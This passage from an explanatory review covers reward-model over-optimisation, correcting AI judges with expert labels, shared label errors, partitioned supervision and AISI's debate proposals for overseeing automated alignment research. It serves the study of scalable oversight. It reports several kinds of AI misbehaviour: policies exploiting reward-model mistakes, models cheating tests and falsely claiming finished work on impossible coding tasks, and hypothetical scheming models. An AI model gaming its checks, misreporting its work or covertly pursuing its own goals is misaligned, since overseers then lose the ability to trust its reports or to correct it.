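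### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues try to keep the reward model accurate without any new labels. Their method, *off-policy corrected reward modelling*, retrains the reward model at intervals and gives each old pair of responses, a and b, the density ratio

w = (π_now(a) × π_now(b)) / (π_start(a) × π_start(b)),

where π_now and π_start are the probabilities that the current and original policies assign to a response. People's preferences do not appear in the formula because their choice between two given responses does not depend on which policy wrote them.

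In theory this makes the old labels represent the current policy, but it also makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose the policy in the example now claims to have tested its code in half its outputs instead of 1%. A pair in which both outputs contain the claim gets a weight of 50 × 50 = 2,500, and a pair in which neither does gets about 0.26. The effective sample size of 100,000 old pairs is then about 160. The paper's error bound is also proportional to the largest weight.

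To limit this problem, Ackermann and colleagues cap the ratio at 10 and raise it to the power 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. They report these win rates against reference answers, according to a larger reward model that also supplied the training labels:

| Policy and task | Standard training | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
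| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Reweighting can hardly explain the large gains on summaries. With a power of 0.001, no pair's weight can rise more than 0.2% above normal (10 to the power 0.001 is 1.002), and a pair that has become a billion times less likely keeps 98% of its weight. Powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70% and 74%, with no clear trend.

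Much of the improvement comes from another change, which is to penalize the policy after each retraining for drifting from its most recent version instead of the original one. In a single run with Pythia 1B, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. The remaining gain may come from retraining itself, since a newly trained reward model makes somewhat different mistakes, and behavior that exploited the old model's mistakes may no longer score well. The paper does not test retraining without weights, which would show whether this explanation is right. It does show that full weights can work on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the method came close to the best possible policy in three rounds.

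The benefit also levels off. In a longer run with Pythia 1B, the third and fourth retrainings raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4% and then 74.9%. No weighting can help with outputs missing from the old data. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 labelled pairs, but a trick the original policy used once in a million responses would more likely than not appear in none of them. If training makes that trick common, new labels are the only way to find out whether people like it.

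### Expert grades for monitoring

Detecting when over-optimisation begins also takes expert grades. In the example, an 80% chance of detecting the fall in quality from 70% to 66% would require about 2,100 expert grades before the fall and as many after it. Waiting until quality reached 60% would reduce this to about 350 each time, but by then half the outputs would contain the false claim. Tracking the judge's average error instead would take about 440 grades each time to detect the problem at 66% quality, because the error has risen from 10 to 18 points by then.

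Ye and Benton track how well the judge and the expert agree about which outputs for the same prompt are better. Training makes an output more likely in proportion to its *advantage*, which is its score minus the average score for that prompt. To a first approximation, a training step therefore changes the average expert score by

η × average of (expert's score × judge's advantage),

where η is the size of the step. The change is positive if the judge and the expert tend to prefer the same outputs.

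Measuring this agreement cleanly took on the order of 1,000 samples. Running a check of that size every 100 steps in a 500-step round would use 5,000 expert grades, more than three times the 1,500 new grades that the smallest version used to update its judge. The developer can reuse monitoring grades to update the judge, but then needs new ones to test whether the update worked.

Agreement is also an unreliable warning sign. The formula overwhelmingly predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling, perhaps because stories can suddenly become incoherent or far too long. With Haiku, over-optimisation was more abrupt, and further updates often did little to restore agreement. The developer therefore has to track the expert's scores directly.

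### How closely the expert models resemble human experts

For research ideas, the strongest models now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-written ideas. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's. The weakest AI judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between two experts on 50 proposals, and of 0.51–0.59 between the best three AI judges and the experts' average. The AI judges' results there are slightly less impressive than they look, because an average is less noisy than one person's scores. A third expert who agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other would correlate at about 0.63 with their average.

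AI judges seem to match people less well on stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an AI judge's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 qualities. The rank correlation exceeded 0.30 for only one, elaboration, which is closely related to length and detail. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites a creative-writing test on which even experts agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Ratings by models from 2024 and earlier had almost no correlation with those experts' ratings.

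A judge that agrees with people on human writing may also do worse on the AI writing that a policy produces. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace an expert in grading answers to German legal problems. The model passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by language models.

Human experts would probably be harder to imitate than the models in Ye and Benton's experiments. Opus 4.1 judged every story by one set of written instructions, which included disliking clichés and explicit philosophical musings. Several human experts would each apply their own standards, and the judge would also have to learn from their disagreements. In the research task, the policy and the expert were both Claude models, which may have made the expert's preferences easier to learn. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified substitute for a human expert. Their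 results also don't account for the expert's own errors. If Opus 4.1 overrates a certain kind of story, a policy that closes 100% of the gap may only have learned to write that kind.

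## Judging alignment research when nobody has reliable labels

In Ye and Benton's experiments, the expert model was right by definition. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, published by four AISI researchers in May 2026, concerns work on which experts are often wrong. It examines a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research on making their successors safe. The plan's main product is an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). The researchers argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

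### Why reviewers may miss the errors

The assessment depends on what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about alignment. No developer can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does. Researchers therefore test substitutes, such as whether the model answers honestly in an evaluation, and then judge how relevant the results are. Scientists have often been wrong about such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, until experiments and the theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct themselves, because a company could deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

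Human research contains such errors too, but the AISI researchers expect them to be harder to catch in AI-written research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can write more than reviewers have time to read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow.

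There is little direct evidence of how many errors reviewers miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Models clearly misreport their work when a task is hard, but evaluators caught all of these cases, so the figures don't measure missed errors.

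Correct papers can also lead to a wrong overall assessment. The AISI researchers imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the probability of scheming is 50% before these results, and each reassuring result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. Ten independent results would reduce the probability of scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the results would be equally reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and another ninety papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

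The main worry with the correction methods in the earlier sections is that the experts and the AI judge make the same mistakes. This is likely if the judge learned from human approval.

### Errors in the trusted labels

Write T for the expert's label, Y for the truth and F for the judge's label. With many labels of both kinds, the difference estimator gives

E[F] − (E[F] − E[T]) = E[T] = E[Y] + E[T − Y],

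which is the truth plus the experts' own mean error. The judge's bias drops out completely. Correction therefore helps only if the experts' mean error is smaller than the judge's.

Suppose that 1,200 of the 3,000 bad outputs in the running example have a flaw that the experts cannot see. The experts pass these as well as the 7,000 good outputs, so their pass rate is 82%. The judge's uncorrected pass rate of 80% is closer to the true 70%.

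How much the judge shares the experts' blind spot doesn't change the corrected rate, but it changes how trustworthy that rate looks. In both columns below, the judge grades 83% of outputs correctly and the experts label 300 of them. In the left column, the judge passes outputs with hidden flaws as often as good ones. In the right column, it passes 45% of bad outputs, whatever is wrong with them.

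| | Judge shares the blind spot | Judge's mistakes are unrelated to the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 94% | 82% |
| Corrected pass rate (true rate 70%) | 82% | 82% |
| 95% margin | ±2.9 points | ±4.9 points |

When the judge and the trusted labels share a mistake, the judge looks better and the confidence interval gets narrower. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a test against an imperfect reference. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* points out that shared errors raise agreement between the test and the reference, although they do not always make the test look more accurate than it is.

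### Alloyed gold standards

Epidemiologists call an imperfect reference an *alloyed gold standard*, a term that Wacholder, Armstrong and Hartge used in the title of a 1993 paper. Whether it spoils regression calibration depends on how its errors relate to those of the cheap measure. Let the questionnaire measure X + U and the diet record X + V, where X is true intake and neither error is related to it. The slope that predicts the diet record from the questionnaire is

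(Var(X) + Cov(U, V)) / (Var(X) + Var(U)).

If the two errors are uncorrelated, this is exactly the λ the correction needs, no matter how noisy the diet records are. *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an "Alloyed Gold Standard"* (Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott, 1997) proved the corresponding result for logistic regression.

In the earlier example, Var(X) was 100, Var(U) was 150, and the true slope of 0.05 appeared as 0.02. Different covariances between the errors give these corrected slopes:

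| Cov(U, V) | Estimated λ | Corrected slope (true slope 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.033 |
| −50 | 0.2 | 0.100 |

When women make similar mistakes on both measures, the correction removes only part of the bias. When they tend to make opposite mistakes, it overcorrects, and here the result is further from the truth than the uncorrected slope.

Spiegelman and colleagues also showed how to use a third measure to estimate the correlation between the errors in the first two, if the third measure's errors are unrelated to theirs. In their data on exercise, vitamins and fats, the correlations tended to be small, and accounting for them changed the results little.

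Kipnis, Midthune and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical evidence of correlated biases in dietary assessment instruments and its implications*, compared the diet reports of 160 women in Cambridge with the nitrogen in their urine, which reflects how much nitrogen they had eaten. The diet records shared errors with the questionnaire. According to their model, the questionnaire could weaken the observed effect of a nutrient 51% more than the standard method suggests, so a study would have to be 2.3 times as large. If this also holds for the nurses, corrections based on their diet records are too small.

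Uncorrelated errors do not help in the same way when labels are pass-or-fail, because the errors in such labels are always related to the true label. In the right-hand column of the previous table, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the experts', and the estimate is still 12 points too high.

### Several imperfect judges instead of trusted labels

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses no trusted labels. Its method needs at least three imperfect measurements whose errors are independent.

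The simplest version works as follows. Let p be the true pass rate and J₁, J₂ and J₃ the values of Youden's J for three judges. If the judges agree beyond chance only because they all respond to the truth, the covariance between the first two judges' grades is

Cov₁₂ = J₁ × J₂ × p(1 − p),

and likewise for the other pairs. Let M be the average product of the three judges' deviations from their own pass rates. Then

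M = J₁ × J₂ × J₃ × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), and

M² / (Cov₁₂ × Cov₁₃ × Cov₂₃) = (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p)).

The left side of the last equation can be computed from the grades alone, and the right side contains only p. If the ratio is 0.762, p is either 0.7 or 0.3, and the sign of M shows which, provided the judges do better than chance. The covariances then give each judge's J, and the pass rates give its sensitivity and specificity. Two judges would not be enough, because their grades give three numbers and there are five unknowns.

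Egami and Shin relax the assumption by letting error rates depend on recorded features of a text, such as its length, difficulty or numerical representation in a language model. The judges' errors then need to be independent only among texts with the same true label and features.

The method turns each judge's grade into a recovered label, much as CleanRM does. The final value for each text is three times the average product of two judges' labels, minus twice the average product of three judges' labels. This cancels most of the error from the estimated sensitivities and specificities. If good texts get a recovered label of 1.1 on average instead of 1, the combination gives 3 × 1.1² − 2 × 1.1³ = 0.968, so an error of 10% shrinks to about 3%.

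In a simulation of 12,973 political advertisements with three labels each, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a majority vote. But the simulated errors were independent by design, so the simulation tests the mathematics without testing whether errors in real labels are independent.

A more informative test used 1,412 real online complaints in China. The question was whether officials were less likely to report a complaint to their superiors if it accused local officials of wrongdoing. GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 labelled the accusations, and experts had labelled them all as well:

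| Labels | Estimated effect | 95% intervals containing the experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all complaints | −1.04 | – |
| One language model | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15–57% |
| Three language models combined, no expert labels | −0.84 | 86% |
| Language models corrected with 500 expert labels | −1.28 | 98% |

The combination did far better than any single model, but its intervals still missed the experts' estimate more often than they should. Two of the three labels came from GPT models, which may have made similar mistakes. Egami and Shin recommend treating models from one family as a single group and using at least three groups. They also suggest including people who have not seen the AI labels, even if those people are less accurate. But Hossain and colleagues found that using models from different companies does not guarantee independence.

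With four or more judges, the grades alone provide some checks, such as whether every set of three judges gives about the same estimate. These checks can miss a blind spot that all the judges share. Suppose each judge passes 95% of the outputs that look good, including those with hidden flaws, and 12% of the rest. The judges' mistakes are independent among outputs that look good, and also among those that look bad. The method therefore measures whether outputs look good instead of whether they are good. It reports a pass rate of 82%, and none of the checks detects the problem, however many such judges there are.

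A small set of correct labels can reveal that the judges' errors aren't independent. If they were, the judges' grades should be uncorrelated among truly bad outputs. In this example, any two judges' grades have a correlation of about 0.67 among those outputs, because both judges tend to pass the ones with hidden flaws. Labeling about 70 randomly chosen outputs, some 20 of which would be bad, would usually be enough to detect this correlation.

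If the test fails, the developer can use the judges' combined ratings as the prediction in a difference estimator, which does not require independence. Egami and Shin warn that passing the test proves little when there are few labels. Alignment research faces a larger difficulty because both the test and the fallback need labels free of the shared error. Experts who cannot see an output's hidden flaws would label it good, and the test would not detect the error.

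### Asking experts only what they can rule out

Sometimes no expert knows the right answer but many can recognize a wrong one. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements to measure a model's accuracy on questions with K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer in that specialist's field is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" rules out one option.

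Let A be the model's accuracy. When the model is right, its answer is never the one ruled out. When it is wrong, the specialist rules out its answer with probability 1 / (K − 1), because each wrong option is equally likely to come up. If q is the share of ruled-out options that the model avoided, then

1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), so A = 1 − (K − 1)(1 − q).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%.

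Ruling out one wrong option gives less information than naming the right one. If each question has K options and the model's accuracy is A, it takes 1 + (K − 2) / A ruled-out options to match the precision of one ordinary label. That is about four with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, estimating GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 300 ordinary labels gave a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 8.0 points from 300 ruled-out options.

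The two kinds of label work better together. When Yin and colleagues sorted medical abstracts by disease, adding ruled-out options to the ordinary labels reduced the standard error of the accuracy estimate from 0.96 points to 0.73. They also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automatic search for AI workflows, and the workflows it found beat ones designed by hand. The weaker labels can therefore help improve a system, but the experiment doesn't show how much better the search would have been with full labels.

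Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists in these experiments, using questions with known answers to generate the replies that perfect specialists would have given. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If a share f of the options they rule out are correct, the estimate falls by f × (KA − 1) on average, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, an error rate of 5% lowers the estimate from 70% to 61%. With 16 options, it would fall to 19%.

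The method also needs a list of possible answers and a specialist for each. A similar method could help find the flaw in an alignment experiment, if a statistician can rule out errors in the analysis and an engineer can rule out errors in the code. But another possible answer is that the experiment has no flaw, and no specialist covers that answer. If every specialist finds nothing wrong, the experiment may be sound, or it may have a flaw outside their areas of expertise.

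### Allowing for errors in unknown places

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The simplest way to use this assumption is to widen an estimate. If experts pass 82% of outputs and may be wrong on up to 5% of them, the true rate lies between 77% and 87%, ignoring sampling error. If they may be wrong on up to 12%, it lies between 70% and 94%, and a developer who requires 75% cannot tell from the labels whether the system meets that requirement.

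AISI applies the assumption to *debate*, a proposed training method in which one AI model, Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, attacks it. People answer only the simple questions on which the argument finally rests. In the modified version, Bob may replace the human answers to up to a fraction ε of all the questions, choosing both the questions and the new answers. If Alice can still win, no errors within that limit could have changed the result. Otherwise, the procedure should report uncertainty.

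Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can change ten answers. He can defeat an argument that depends on a single answer, but not one that rests on the majority answer to 30 separate questions, because he would have to change at least 15 of them.

UK AISI identifies a serious gap. The share of questions people get wrong, ε, depends on the mix of questions. People may be right about 99% of the questions they usually face, but trained debaters could steer every argument toward the other 1%. Developers can instead measure ε on the questions that come up in debates, but that mix changes as the debaters learn, much as a policy's outputs change during training.

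In practice, Bob also cannot write out his choice for every possible question. AISI suggests keeping a frozen copy of Bob and asking it about each question separately, while checking on random questions that the copy does not object too often. The copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which could be very hard. So far the proposal is theoretical and has not been tested in experiments.

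A commenter on the post asks how anyone could measure ε without correct answers. One reply is to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and more time. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, but this chooses ε for convenience and doesn't show that people's errors stay below it. The same commenter objects that only a tiny share of all questions may be relevant to a given claim. If Bob can choose his set after seeing the claim, he could rewrite the answers to all of those questions, and the procedure would report uncertainty about almost everything.

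*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* notes that debate normally breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that may all depend on the same hidden assumption. Even if each small question were answered correctly, the overall assessment could still be wrong because it missed that dependence.

The AISI researchers recommend testing oversight methods on problems where someone knows the answer. For example, non-experts can judge work that experts can check, or agents can continue research projects whose results came out after the agents' training data ends. Such tests would provide trusted labels and a first estimate of how often reviewers are wrong. Applying that estimate to alignment research requires measurement stability, the assumption that reviewers err at the same rate on unsolved problems as on solved ones.
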